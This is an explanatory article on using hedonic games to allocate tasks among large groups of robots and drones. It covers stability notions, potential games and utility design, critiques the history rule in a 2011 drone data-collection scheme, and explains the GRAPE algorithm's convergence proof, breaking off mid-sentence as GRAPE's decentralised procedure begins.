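# Hedonic games for allocating tasks among large groups of cooperating robots and drones

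## Hedonic games and the task allocation problem

A hedonic game is a mathematical model of how groups form. Each participant, or agent, ranks the groups it could belong to without considering how the agents outside them are grouped. The model comes from economics, where the agents are people. Engineers borrowed it for robots, drones and radio nodes that have to split themselves among tasks or channels without a central planner. Each machine uses a formula to score the groups it could join, and it switches whenever another group scores higher. Its "preference" is only this score. If the switching stops, the resulting groups are the assignment. The switching may also continue forever or stop at a poor assignment, and most work in this field tries to guarantee that it stops and to limit how poor the assignment can be.

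### The problem

Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017), in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, which introduced a system named GRAPE, state the problem in a clean form. There are more agents than tasks. Each agent can do at most one task, since cheap mass-produced robots have limited abilities, but a task may need several agents. An agent may also pick the void task, which means doing nothing and is worth zero. Agent $i$ gets utility $u_i(t,p)$ from working on task $t$ when $p$ agents, itself included, are on it. The designer wants the assignment with the highest global utility, the sum of all the agents' individual utilities:

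$$\max \sum_i u_i\big(t(i),\,p(i)\big)$$

where $t(i)$ is the task agent $i$ works on and $p(i)$ is the number of agents there. The agents on one task form a coalition. A partition is a division of all the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. The applications that Jang and colleagues have in mind include environmental monitoring, disaster management, relaying radio traffic and jamming radar.

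The problem is hard because tasks take several robots. If each task needed only one, the designer could rate each robot for each task separately, and the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from the 1950s, would find the best assignment for hundreds of robots within a second. When robots share tasks, the value of assigning a robot to a task depends on which others are assigned to it, so the designer has to score whole groups. In its general form this is the set partitioning problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of robots.

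### Why nobody searches all the partitions

The number of ways to divide $n$ agents into groups is the $n$th Bell number. *Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists the first few dozen. Five agents have 52 partitions, ten have 115,975, and twenty have 51,724,158,235,372. A computer that checked a billion partitions a second would need about 14 hours for twenty agents and 147 years for twenty-five. These counts don't include the choice of which group does which task. If each of twenty agents picks one of five tasks or the void task, there are $6^{20}$ assignments, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

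Dynamic programming is much faster than listing every way to divide the agents into coalitions. It works through the coalitions from the smallest up and records whether each is worth more whole or split in two, reusing the answers for the smaller pieces. Each agent is either outside the coalition under study, in its first piece, or in its second, which gives roughly $3^n$ cases for $n$ agents. For twenty agents, that is 3.5 billion cases, compared with 52 trillion possible divisions. The growth is still exponential, and *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives $3^n$ as the running time of the exact dynamic-programming methods.

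The newest exact search method has the same limit. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) addresses a slightly simpler problem, in which each coalition has a fixed value regardless of its task. The algorithm groups partitions into families by the sizes of their coalitions, so with four agents, "two pairs" is one family and "one pair and two singles" is another. A preliminary step determines which coalition sizes the algorithm must split to cover every family. During the search, the algorithm discards any family whose highest possible total value is below that of the best partition found so far. In a worst-case test with this discarding turned off, it took 0.011 seconds for 15 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, while an older dynamic-programming method took 24.7 seconds for 22.

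The new search is about three times faster, but the tests stop at 22 agents. Between 15 and 22 agents, the running time grew by a factor of about 2.6 for each extra agent. If that rate held, 40 agents would take more than five years and 50 would take tens of thousands of years. The algorithm must also store a value for every possible coalition, which means about a quadrillion values for 50 agents. Exact search is therefore infeasible for a swarm of hundreds.

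In the setting of Jang and colleagues, each agent knows only its own utilities. It learns from its neighbours which agents have currently chosen which tasks, but this information may be out of date. A central planner would also have to collect every agent's utilities over the same radio links, and collect them again whenever a robot broke down or a new task appeared.

### What a hedonic game is

Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, studied people who carry out activities in groups and care which group they are in. Each person's utility depends on the goods they consume and the coalition they belong to. Engineers adopted the simpler model used in *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) and *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002), where a player's payoff depends only on who else is in the coalition.

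A hedonic game consists of a finite set of agents $N$ and, for each agent $a$, a ranking of all the coalitions that contain $a$. The ranking must be complete (the agent can compare any two coalitions, though it may be indifferent between them) and transitive. For a partition $\pi$ of $N$, $\pi(a)$ denotes the coalition that contains $a$. Agent $a$ prefers partition $\pi'$ to $\pi$ exactly when it prefers $\pi'(a)$ to $\pi(a)$, so it is indifferent to how the agents outside its coalition are grouped.

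Written out in full, such a ranking is enormous. With twenty agents, each one could be in $2^{19}$ = 524,288 different coalitions. Practical work therefore restricts the preferences to some form that fits in a short list, and two forms matter most here:

- In an *additively separable* game, agent $a$ assigns a number $v_a(b)$ to every other agent $b$, and its utility for a coalition is the sum of those numbers over the other members. Nineteen numbers per agent are enough for twenty agents.
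- Under *anonymous preferences*, an agent looks only at the task and the number of agents on it, and their identities make no difference. With twenty agents and five tasks the list has a hundred entries, plus the void task. (In the economics papers there are no tasks, and anonymous preferences depend on group size alone.)

Jang and colleagues chose anonymous preferences because their robots are interchangeable. Two identical robots can still rank the tasks differently, for instance because one is closer to a task.

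### Nash, individual and core stability

A partition is stable when no agent, or no group of agents, has both a reason and an opportunity to change it. Notions of stability differ in what they count as an opportunity.

A partition is *Nash stable* if no agent would gain by moving alone to another coalition, with or without that coalition's consent. Moving to an empty task, or off to be alone, counts as a move too. With anonymous preferences the condition is that, for every agent $i$ and every other task $t$ that now has $p_t$ agents on it,

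$$u_i\big(t(i),\,p(i)\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(t,\,p_t+1\big).$$

The $+1$ is there because the agent has to count itself among the workers at its destination.

*Individual stability* is a weaker condition. An agent may join a coalition only if no current member would be worse off, and a partition is individually stable if no agent would benefit from such a move. A partition is *core stable* (or "in the core") if no set of agents, from any of the current coalitions, could form a new coalition that makes them all strictly better off.

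An example with three robots is enough to show how these differ. Suppose robots 1 and 2 work well together, and each gains 2 points from the other. Robot 3 is slow and gets in the way, so robots 1 and 2 each lose 1 point when grouped with it, while it gains 1 point from each of them. A robot on its own gets 0.

| Partition | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Nash stable | Individually stable | Core stable |
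|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| All three together | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | no |

The first partition is not Nash stable, because robot 3 would go from 0 to 2 by joining the pair. It is individually stable if robots 1 and 2 can block robot 3, since each would drop from 2 to 1. It is also in the core, because neither 1 nor 2 can get more than 2 anywhere. In the second partition, no robot gains by leaving alone, since it would get 0. But robots 1 and 2 would get 2 each if they left together, so the partition is not in the core. Global utility is 4 in both partitions, so the designer's objective does not favor either one.

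Nash stability implies individual stability, since a partition that withstands every move by a single agent also withstands the moves made with consent. As the table shows, Nash stability neither implies core stability nor follows from it. In *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, Zech and Bullinger (2025) define the stability notions for single-agent moves by two thresholds. One is the share of the old coalition that must favour the departure, and the other is the share of the new coalition that must favour the arrival, with indifferent members left out of both. Setting both thresholds to zero gives Nash stability. Setting both to one gives every affected agent a veto. This produces the weakest notion, *contractual individual stability*, which is the only one in the family that some partition satisfies in every game.

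### Two robots that never settle

A Nash stable assignment may not exist, even with only two robots and two identical tasks. Suppose robot A gets 2 if it shares a task and 1 if it works alone, while robot B gets 1 if it shares and 2 if it works alone.

Suppose both robots start on task 1. B gets 1 point and would get 2 by itself, so it moves to task 2. A, now alone with 1 point, follows B to task 2, where it gets 2. That puts B back on 1 point, so B returns to task 1, and A follows, which brings the robots back to where they started after four moves. Two working robots can be assigned to two tasks in only four ways, and this cycle passes through all of them. Neither robot would stay on the void task, because it gives 0 points and either real task gives at least 1. Therefore, no Nash stable partition exists.

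*Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Kraiczy, 2024) gives the same example with two people, Alice, who wants to be alone, and Bob, who wants to be with Alice, and reports that the literature sometimes calls it "run-and-chase". The robots' preferences are anonymous and about as simple as preferences can be, so keeping preference lists short does not prevent the chase. Monitoring the global utility would not help either, because it is 3 at every step. The chase would end if a robot needed consent to join another. B could then block A's arrival, so A would have to stay where it was, and the partition with the robots apart would be individually stable.

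Bullinger and Kraiczy studied how common such cases are in additively separable games with random values, drawing each $v_a(b)$ independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1. They proved that the probability of a Nash stable partition tends to zero as the number of agents grows. In the same random games, an efficient algorithm finds, with high probability, a partition that is individually stable and in which no agent can leave its coalition without making some former partner worse off. The obstacle to stability in large random games is therefore that Nash stability lets agents move without anyone's consent. Designers would not give robots random preferences, so the result does not predict how engineered systems will behave, but it does suggest that they should not count on getting Nash stability by chance. In general, even deciding whether a given game has a Nash stable partition is computationally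 hard.

### Potential games

The usual way to rule out a chase is to show that the game is a potential game, meaning that a single function $\Phi$ on partitions rises whenever any agent gains by moving alone.

If agents move one at a time, and only when they gain, every move raises $\Phi$, so they can never return to an earlier partition. There are finitely many partitions, so the moves must end. They can end only at a partition where no agent gains by moving, which is Nash stable. In the chase above, four profitable moves lead back to the start, so no such function exists for that game.

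The best-known example, due to Bogomolnaia and Jackson, is an additively separable game in which values are mutual, so that $v_a(b) = v_b(a)$ for every pair. Let $\Phi$ be the sum of these values over all pairs that share a coalition. When agent $a$ leaves coalition $C$ for coalition $D$, $\Phi$ loses the values of $a$'s pairs in $C$ and gains those of its pairs in $D$, which is exactly the change in $a$'s own utility. Every profitable move therefore raises $\Phi$, so every such game has a Nash stable partition. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, extends the result from pairs to larger sets whose value is the same for all their members. The chase lacks this symmetry because A gains a point from being with B, while B loses one.

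For the same reason, a stable partition always exists when everyone affected by a move can veto it. Each permitted move benefits the mover, harms no one in the coalition it leaves or the one it joins, and leaves everyone else's utility unchanged. Total utility therefore rises with every permitted move and serves as the potential.

A potential function guarantees that agents eventually stop moving between coalitions, but not that they stop soon. Zech and Bullinger examined moves under full veto rights in additively separable games, starting with every agent alone. Some sequence of moves always reaches a stable partition in a number of steps proportional to the number of agents, but an unlucky sequence can take exponentially many. A robot team that must decide before its batteries run down needs a bound on the number of moves as well as a proof that they stop.

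### Why machines with one owner get selfish preferences

Economists take people's preferences as given, but the designer of a drone fleet chooses the drones' preferences. The fleet usually has one owner with one goal, and each drone can serve that goal by pursuing the preferences it was given. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) states that the agents are not competitors and that the operator designs their utilities to distribute the global objective among them. The designer first chooses utilities and a notion of equilibrium, then finds a procedure by which the agents reach that equilibrium using only the information they have.

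Setting each agent's utility equal to the whole objective $W$ is the most direct choice. Any move that helps the mover then helps the team, but each agent needs to know what the entire team is doing. A more economical choice is the agent's marginal contribution, the amount by which $W$ would fall if the agent were absent:

$$u_i(x) = W(x_i,\,x_{-i}) - W(\varnothing,\,x_{-i})$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s choice of task, $x_{-i}$ is everyone else's choices, and $\varnothing$ means that $i$ does nothing. The second term is the same whatever $i$ chooses, so it cancels when $i$ compares two options. As *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) explains, any move that benefits an agent therefore raises $W$ by the amount the agent gains. The game is a potential game with the designer's objective as the potential, and every assignment that maximises $W$ is an equilibrium.

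In task allocation, if $W$ is a sum over tasks and the value $v_t(S_t)$ of task $t$ depends only on the set $S_t$ of agents working on it, the terms for all the other tasks also cancel. This leaves agent $i$ with utility $v_t(S_t) - v_t(S_t \setminus \{i\})$, which depends only on the agent's own coalition. The game is therefore hedonic, and an agent can work out its utility by looking at one task.

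However, other assignments may be equilibria too. Suppose task 1 is worth 10, but only if two robots do it, and task 2 is worth 1 for each robot on it. If both robots are on task 2, each contributes 1, for a total of 2. Either robot would contribute nothing by moving to task 1 alone, so both stay, although the team could achieve 10. (With both robots on task 1, each one's marginal contribution is 10, so their utilities add up to 20, which differs from the team total of 10 that the designer wants to maximise.) According to Paccagnan (2018), *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, the approach is useful precisely when the agents' utilities differ from the system's objective, because the designer can then choose utilities whose equilibria are good. What the agents can observe also matters. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) covers cases where some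 agents see only part of what the others do, or nothing at all.

The remaining choice is the notion of stability. Engineers mostly prefer Nash stability because, as Jang and colleagues point out, agents can reach a Nash stable partition without needing each other's consent. Each agent picks the task it prefers and tells its neighbours. Under individual stability, an agent that wants to join a coalition of fifty has to find out whether any of the fifty would be worse off, and some of them may have left by the time the answers arrive. Core stability needs even more coordination, since groups scattered across the network would have to discover that they could all gain by leaving together. Jang and colleagues grant that schemes with negotiation or voting usually find better assignments, because they can make one agent worse off for the good of the team. Schemes without negotiation or voting need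 less communication and computing, which matters more as the swarm grows.

Dropping the permission requirement also removes what would have stopped robot A from following robot B. The designer therefore has to choose preferences that make the moves end, either by building in a potential or by imposing some other condition. GRAPE uses social inhibition, under which no agent ever prefers more co-workers on a task to fewer.

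## Drones that collect data: the 2011 scheme of Saad and colleagues

One way to make agents eventually stop moving between coalitions is to forbid them to return to coalitions they have left. Saad, Han and three colleagues (2010) used this rule in *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents*, which presents a scheme for drones and other mobile radio stations that collect data. The paper appeared online in December 2010 and in print in 2011. The five researchers knew of no earlier use of hedonic games in communications.

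### Queues, collectors and relays

In this scheme, a task is a source of data, such as a group of sensors or a surveillance camera, whose radio is too weak to reach a distant receiver. Fixed-size packets arrive at task $i$ randomly at an average rate $\lambda_i$ and wait in a queue until a drone comes. There are more tasks than agents, the reverse of the case Jang and colleagues consider, so an agent may have to serve several tasks.

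Agents and tasks are both players, so a coalition contains both. A task can leave one coalition for another, just as an agent can. One operator owns all the agents, but the tasks may belong to other companies.

The agents of a coalition travel from task to task in a fixed cycle and empty each queue before they move on. Some act as collectors and pool their radio capacity, so two collectors that can each send 768 kilobits per second (kbps) can send 1,536 kbps together. The others act as relays, which hover at equal intervals along the line from the current task to the receiver and pass the packets on.

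The probability that a packet is transmitted successfully over a hop of length $D$ is $e^{-cD^\alpha}$, where $c$ depends on noise, transmission power and packet size, and $\alpha$ describes how fast the signal fades with distance. The simulations use $\alpha = 3$, so a relay at the midpoint reduces $D^3$ in the exponent to $2(D/2)^3 = D^3/4$. Adding relays therefore gets more packets through, while adding collectors shortens the wait at the queues.

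### What a coalition is worth

The value of a coalition $S$ depends on three quantities:

- The throughput $L_S$ is the sum of the tasks' arrival rates, each multiplied by the probability that a packet from that task reaches the receiver.
- The load $\rho_S$ is the total arrival rate divided by the collectors' pooled capacity. If it reaches 1, packets arrive at least as fast as the collectors can send them and the delay has no limit.
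- The delay $W_S$ is a weighted sum of the average waits at the tasks, in which busier tasks count for more. It grows with the flying time between tasks and with the load.

The coalition's value is

$$v(S)=\delta\,\frac{L_S^{\,\beta}}{W_S^{\,1-\beta}}\quad\text{if }\rho_S<1,\qquad v(S)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $\delta$ is a price that the operator sets, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, weights throughput against delay. A player on its own is also worth 0, because collecting data requires both a drone and a task.

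Every member of a coalition $S$ gets the same share, $v(S)/|S|$, where $|S|$ counts both agents and tasks. Saad and colleagues chose the equal split because neither agents nor tasks can earn anything without the other. Each member's payoff depends only on who is in its coalition, as a hedonic game requires. The preferences are not anonymous, because a task's location and the amount of data it produces affect the payoff.

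Unlike the marginal contribution described earlier, an equal split can reward moves that harm the team. Suppose a coalition of six players is worth 52, and a task that gets 5 elsewhere could join it. If joining would cut the coalition's value to 36, the task would still gain, because its share would be 36/7, or about 5.1. Global utility can therefore fall when a player makes a profitable move, so it cannot serve as a potential.

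The agents' preferences contain two further rules. With $h(i)$ for the history of agent $i$, a list of coalitions it has been in, the agent scores a coalition $S$ as

$$u_i(S)=\begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } i \text{ is in } S \text{ now and is its only agent}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } S \text{ is in } h(i)\\[2pt] v(S)/|S| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first line prevents an agent from leaving tasks that no other agent serves, however much it could gain elsewhere. This line makes sense only for an agent that has tasks, because read literally it would also keep an idle drone idle forever. Tasks have no such restriction, so their preferences consist of the other two lines.

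This prevents tasks from being deserted but not from being overloaded. Suppose two collectors serve eight video streams of 128 kbps each, 1,024 kbps in all. If one collector leaves for a better coalition, the other cannot keep up with its capacity of 768 kbps, and it may not leave because it is the only remaining agent. The streams are then worth 0 to everyone and would have to move to other drones. Saad and colleagues argue that no overloaded coalition can form because nobody gains by joining one, but this argument doesn't cover departures.

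### The switching algorithm

The scheme works in rounds:

1. The operator's command centre tells the agents where the tasks are and how fast data arrives at each. The agents announce themselves to the tasks.
2. The players take turns. On its turn, an agent works out its payoff in each coalition that it could join. A task asks the agents, over a control channel, what it would get by joining them.
3. If some coalition scores strictly higher than the present one, the player moves to the best on offer. It needs nobody's consent. It adds the coalition it has left to its history.
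4. When no player gains by moving, the agents start their rounds of data collection.
5. If tasks move, appear or disappear, the agents stop after a fixed period and the procedure starts again from the first step. The players may clear their histories before they do so.

To score a coalition, the agents need a short route through its tasks, which is the travelling salesman problem. They approximate a solution with the nearest-neighbour method, in which they always fly to the closest unvisited task. They also try every way of dividing themselves into collectors and relays and keep the best. In one simulated coalition with three agents and three tasks, two collectors and one relay gave a value of 52.25, one collector and two relays gave 45.19, and three collectors gave 10.59.

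### Two versions of the history rule

To prove convergence, Saad and colleagues argue that every switch produces a partition that has not occurred before. They conclude that the switching must end, as in a potential game, and that it ends at a Nash stable partition.

The argument depends on the claim that no partition recurs, and whether that is true depends on what the history contains. The paper gives two different rules for this. In the definition of the preferences, the history contains every coalition "that player i was a part of in the past". In the algorithm, a player records only the coalitions that it leaves by its own move. The rules give different histories when another player changes the coalition. If A joins B's coalition, B's old coalition no longer exists, but B did not leave it, so only the first rule includes it in B's history.

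The difference matters in the earlier example, where robot A, which prefers company, chases robot B, which prefers to work alone. Suppose that each of the two tasks also has a resident robot that never gains by moving, so neither A nor B is ever alone on a task and the rule against desertion does not apply. A and B both start on task 1.

| Move | Allowed if the history holds every past coalition? | Allowed if it holds only coalitions the player left? |
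|---|---|---|
| B moves to task 2 | yes | yes |
| A follows to task 2 | yes | yes |
| B returns to task 1 | yes | yes |
| A follows to task 1 | no, A was in this coalition at the start | yes |
| Result | the robots stop after three moves | the four moves repeat forever |

In the last column, B's history fills with coalitions that include A, and A's history fills with coalitions that do not include B. Neither robot ever prefers to return to a coalition in its history, so the history rule never blocks a move. The convergence theorem is therefore false for the history rule as the algorithm states it.

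The theorem holds under the broader rule, and the number of switches has a tighter bound than the number of partitions. A player moves only to a coalition that scores above zero, which means it has never been in that coalition, so each switch creates a coalition that has never existed before. With $n$ players there are fewer than $2^n$ coalitions, and so fewer than $2^n$ switches. For 5 agents and 10 tasks, $n = 15$ and the bound is 32,768, compared with 1.38 billion partitions.

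### Stable only because of the history

The chase stops with B on task 1 and A on task 2. This partition is not Nash stable under the original payoffs, because A gets 1 and would get 2 by joining B. No other partition in this game is Nash stable under those payoffs either. The final partition is stable only under the payoffs as changed by the history, which give A zero for joining B.

The proof does not use the formula for $v(S)$ or the equal split. It would work for almost any payoffs, including those for which no stable partition exists, so we can learn little about the payoffs from it. A limit of ten moves per player would also stop the players from switching coalitions forever, but that would not make the final partition Nash stable.

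Saad and colleagues defend the rule as a basic form of learning, arguing that an agent has no incentive to return to a coalition it has left. But the agent left because another coalition offered a higher payoff at the time, and that payoff can fall. If an agent gave up a payoff of 5 for one of 8, and its new partners then left and its payoff dropped to 2, it would have good reason to go back.

A published example with an equal split has the same defect. Hasan, Altman and colleagues (2012) adopted the history rule in *The Coalitional Switch off Game of Service Providers*, where three mobile phone operators save energy by sharing base stations and switching some off. Alone, operators 1, 2 and 3 save 0.75, 12.52 and 3.04 units respectively. Operators 1 and 2 together save 14.18, 1 and 3 save 3.96, 2 and 3 save 15.97, and all three save 17.13.

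The three operators start out separate. Operator 1 joins operator 2, and each gets 7.09. Operator 2 would get 12.52 by going back to being alone, but the rule forbids that, so it moves to operator 3 and gets 7.99. Operator 1 then joins them, and each of the three gets 5.71. Operator 2 stays, though it gets less than half of what it could save alone. Hasan and colleagues call this partition Nash stable. But under the equal-split payoffs, none of the five possible partitions is Nash stable, because in each of them at least one operator gains by moving.

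The two versions of the history also conflict here. In the step-by-step record, operator 2's history contains only {1, 2}, the coalition that operator 2 itself left. Under the explanation, however, operator 2 cannot be alone again, even though it stopped being alone because operator 1 joined it.

Hasan and colleagues also found a remedy that changes the split and needs no memory. They looked for shares that make the preferences additively separable with mutual values, the case in which a potential exists. In their example all three operators still end up together, but they get 1.07, 12.96 and 3.11. Each does better than it would alone, so the partition is Nash stable in the ordinary sense. However, the calculation has a constraint for every possible coalition of two or more, and for some games no such shares exist. *On the Nash Stability in the Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2014) adds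 that a Nash stable partition always exists if the members of a coalition may receive less in total than the coalition earns. That result does not cover the drone scheme, whose equal split distributes everything the coalition earns.

It can make sense for payoffs to depend on history. In *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation*, Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022) studied agents that permanently lower their value for a member by one point each time it leaves their coalition. In additively separable games, where an agent's utility is the sum of its values for its partners, the moves then always end if no agent moves to a coalition it likes less than being alone. If one agent keeps following another that keeps leaving, the follower's value for the other eventually falls so low that it stops following. When utilities were averages instead of sums and agents could move to coalitions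 they liked less than being alone, Boehmer and colleagues found a sequence of moves that never ends.

They describe the end of such a chase as stable "because of the history of the coalition formation process", which also accurately describes the drone scheme's result. People's preferences may really change through that history, since someone whose partner has left five times may no longer want that partner, but a coalition of drones delivers the same throughput on a drone's second visit as on its first.

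How much this matters depends on who owns the players. The owner of a fleet wants the drones to stop switching and start working, and can program them to accept a payoff below the best available. In the two-robot chase, the owner loses nothing because global utility never changes. An independent company can refuse, and Hasan and colleagues note that their rule is valid only if all the players agree to it. The tasks in the drone scheme may belong to such companies, and Saad and colleagues describe the tasks as acting solely in their own interest. Their owners would have reason to ignore a rule that makes them accept less than they could otherwise get.

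### What the simulations measured

Saad and colleagues tested the scheme in simulation on a 4 km by 4 km square with the receiver at the centre. The drones flew at 60 km/h and could each send 768 kbps. On average, half of the tasks were voice sources producing 32 kbps, and the rest were video sources producing 128 kbps. The parameter $\beta$ was 0.7, which suits data that can tolerate some delay.

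The baseline assigns each agent an equal number of neighbouring tasks. With five agents and up to 25 tasks, the hedonic scheme's average payoff per player was at least 30.26% higher than the baseline's. Each coalition divides its whole value among its members, so the average payoff is the global utility divided by the number of players, and global utility was higher by the same percentage.

The 30.26% gain is in a value that combines throughput and delay, so it does not mean 30% more data. With $\beta = 0.7$, a coalition could achieve this gain by delivering 46% more data with the same delay, or by cutting the delay by 59% with the same throughput. The baseline is also easy to beat, because its drones work separately and can neither pool their capacity nor relay for each other. Some of the gain may therefore come from teamwork that any sensible planner would have allowed. The comparison does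 not show how far the scheme falls short of the best assignment, although an exact search would be feasible with 5 agents and 10 tasks.

An earlier conference paper on the same model, *A Selfish Approach to Coalition Formation among Unmanned Air Vehicles in Wireless Networks* (2009), reported a gain of at least 61.96% over a baseline described in the same words. The size of the gain evidently depends a good deal on the settings.

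The results also depend on the order in which players take their turns. The authors shuffled this order and recorded the best, average and worst results. With five agents, the worst order did about as well as the baseline. Order would be expected to matter when early moves determine which coalitions players cannot join later, but it would also matter in an ordinary game with several stable partitions. The measurements do not include how often the history rule blocked a profitable move, so it is unclear how many of the final partitions were Nash stable under the original payoffs.

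The hedonic scheme's advantage over the baseline shrank as the drones got busier. At 40 tasks, which would take up about 83% of the five drones' combined capacity, its average payoff was close to the baseline's. With 20 tasks, three drones did no better than the baseline, while with seven drones even the worst order of play beat it by 29%. The advantage also depended on the weight given to delay. The two methods performed alike for small $\beta$, where delay counts most, but the hedonic scheme led by 19.56% at $\beta = 0.55$.

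Further tests used five drones and 10 or 20 tasks that moved for five minutes. With 20 tasks, a coalition kept the same members for about 124 seconds on average when the tasks moved at 10 km/h, and 42 seconds when they moved at 50 km/h. A drone flies 700 metres in 42 seconds, less than a fifth of the width of the area, so many coalitions must have changed before their drones had finished one round of the tasks. In tests that began with 15 tasks and had tasks arrive and depart over ten minutes, the average coalition size hardly changed for long periods at two arrivals or departures a minute, and varied much more at five. These tests show that the coalitions change when the tasks do, but not whether the payoffs stay high.

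Clearing the histories makes sense when tasks change, since a coalition that was poor earlier may now be good. But some partitions were stable only because of the histories. In the chase above, A would start chasing B again as soon as the histories were empty, even if no task had changed.

An operator might prefer to repair the old partition with as few moves as possible, but this is hard in general. Frank, Novaković and Romen (2026) proved in *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation* that finding a nearby Nash stable partition after agents change their valuations is NP-complete in additively separable games.

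These networks are all small, and the largest had five drones and 40 tasks. Each agent needs to know the current partition, the position and data rate of every task, and the capacity and speed of every other agent. For five drones, the command centre can supply most of this in advance, but the partition changes with every switch. Zhu Han, one of the scheme's designers, later co-wrote a survey of drone communications, *Game-Theoretic Approaches for Wireless Communications with Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Mkiramweni, Yang and colleagues, 2018). The survey describes traditional game models as impractical for dealing with radio interference in very large fleets, because every player has to collect information about all the others and the time to reach equilibrium grows with the number of players.

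## GRAPE: how robots that avoid crowds reach a stable assignment

GRAPE, short for "GRoup Agent Partitioning and placing Event", has no history rule. A robot may return to a task it has left, and Jang and colleagues rely on the robots' preferences to bring the moves to an end. With $u_i(t,p)$ again standing for robot $i$'s utility from task $t$ when $p$ robots work on it, the preferences must satisfy social inhibition:

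$$u_i(t,p)\;\ge\;u_i(t,p+1)\quad\text{for every robot } i,\ \text{task } t\ \text{and number } p.$$

The paper's name for this is "single-peaked at one" (SPAO), because a robot values a task most when no other robot is on it. The condition only covers comparisons between different numbers of robots on the same task, so a robot may prefer sharing one task with fifty others to doing another alone. Robots from different organisations can also take part if they all have SPAO preferences.

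### Why a robot would prefer fewer co-workers

Robots that work close together get in each other's way. Jang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which larger teams produced more in total but less per robot. Something similar happens when robots share a resource, just as extra cars on a road slow everyone down.

The team's total reward may still rise as each robot's share falls. In one of the two reward functions used to test GRAPE, $p$ robots on a task might earn $10\log_2(p+1)$ between them. One robot then earns 10, three earn 20 and seven earn 30, but an equal share falls from 10 to 6.7 to 4.3. In the other, the total peaks at a desired number of robots $n_d$ and then declines. Each robot's share is $(r^{\max}/n_d)\,e^{1-p/n_d}$, where $r^{\max}$ is the peak reward, and it falls with every robot added.

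Social inhibition rules out tasks that one robot cannot do alone. If lifting a beam takes two robots, a robot holding one end gains when a second robot arrives. GRAPE has a workaround for such tasks that changes the utilities.

### Three robots and two tasks

Suppose task 1 has a reward of 12 and task 2 has a reward of 10, however many robots do them, and the robots on a task share its reward equally. Three robots start on the void task and choose in turn.

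| Turn | Utility on task 1 | Utility on task 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 12 | 10 | task 1 |
| Robot 2 | 12/2 = 6 | 10 | task 2 |
| Robot 3 | 12/2 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 | task 1 |

Robots 1 and 3 now get 6 each, and either would get 5 by moving to task 2. Robot 2 gets 10 and would get 4 by moving to task 1. No robot would gain by moving, so the partition is Nash stable.

No robot had to reconsider here, but that can change when travel reduces a robot's payoff. Suppose a fourth robot arrives close to task 1, and traveling to task 2 would reduce its payoff by 3. It would get 12/3 = 4 on task 1 and 5 − 3 = 2 on task 2, so it joins task 1. Robots 1 and 3 now get 4 each, but either could get 5 on task 2. Robot 1 moves there, no other robot then wants to move, and the partition is stable again with two robots on each task. With more tasks, one arrival can set off a longer chain of moves,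 and the convergence proof works by limiting the length of these chains.

### Why a stable partition always exists

GRAPE builds on a 2015 paper by Andreas Darmann, *Group Activity Selection from Ordinal Preferences*. *Group Activity Selection Problems* (Darmann and Lang, 2017) illustrates the setting with a workshop whose organisers have to divide the participants among a hike, a bus trip and a table tennis competition. Participants care about the activity and how many others take part. If they all have "decreasing preferences", another name for social inhibition, a Nash stable assignment always exists and a computer can find it efficiently. Darmann's algorithm is centralised, and Jang and colleagues say it needs on the order of $n^2 m$ iterations for $n$ agents and $m$ tasks. They reduced this to $n^2$ and proposed a way to do without the central computer.

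The proof adds the robots one at a time. A single robot takes its favourite task, which is trivially stable. Now suppose that $k-1$ robots have reached a Nash stable partition, with $p_t$ of them on each task $t$, and a $k$-th robot arrives. It joins the task it likes best, say task $a$, which now has $p_a+1$ robots.

Only the robots on $a$ can now want to move. Those on other tasks have as many co-workers as before, and no other task has become more attractive. If everyone on $a$ is content, the partition is stable. Otherwise one of them moves to the task it likes best, say $b$. Task $a$ is then back to $p_a$ robots and $b$ has $p_b+1$, so there is still exactly one task with one robot more than in the old partition. (If the robot chooses the void task instead, nobody there minds and the moves end.)

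A robot that has moved during this chain never needs to move again. It preferred $b$ even though, on its arrival, $b$ was as crowded as it would get during the chain and every other task was as empty as it would get. Later changes can only make $b$ less crowded or other tasks more crowded, and because of social inhibition, neither gives the robot a reason to leave.

Each of the $k$ robots therefore moves at most once before the partition is stable again. Adding the robots one after another takes at most

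$$1+2+\dots+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

moves. For three robots that is 6, and for 320 robots it is 51,360. The bound is for iterations in which a robot actually moves, so those in which it looks at its options and stays put are extra. It is also far from what happens in practice: in Jang and colleagues' simulations with 320 robots and five tasks, the robots settled after about 1,300 to 1,400 moves.

The same argument applies when a robot joins a mission already under way. If the other robots are in a stable partition when it arrives, at most $n$ moves restore stability, where $n$ is the number of robots including the newcomer.

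### How the robots agree without a central planner

The proof has one robot moving at a time, and everyone knowing the result. Real robots hear only from their neighbours, sometimes late, and several may decide at the same moment. In GRAPE, each robot therefore keeps

- its own copy of the partition, which is a list of all the robots and their tasks;
- a counter of how many moves have gone into that copy;
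- a random number between 0 and 1, which the paper calls a random time stamp, although it does not measure time.

At the start, every copy has all the robots on the void task and every counter is at zero. Each robot then repeats three steps:

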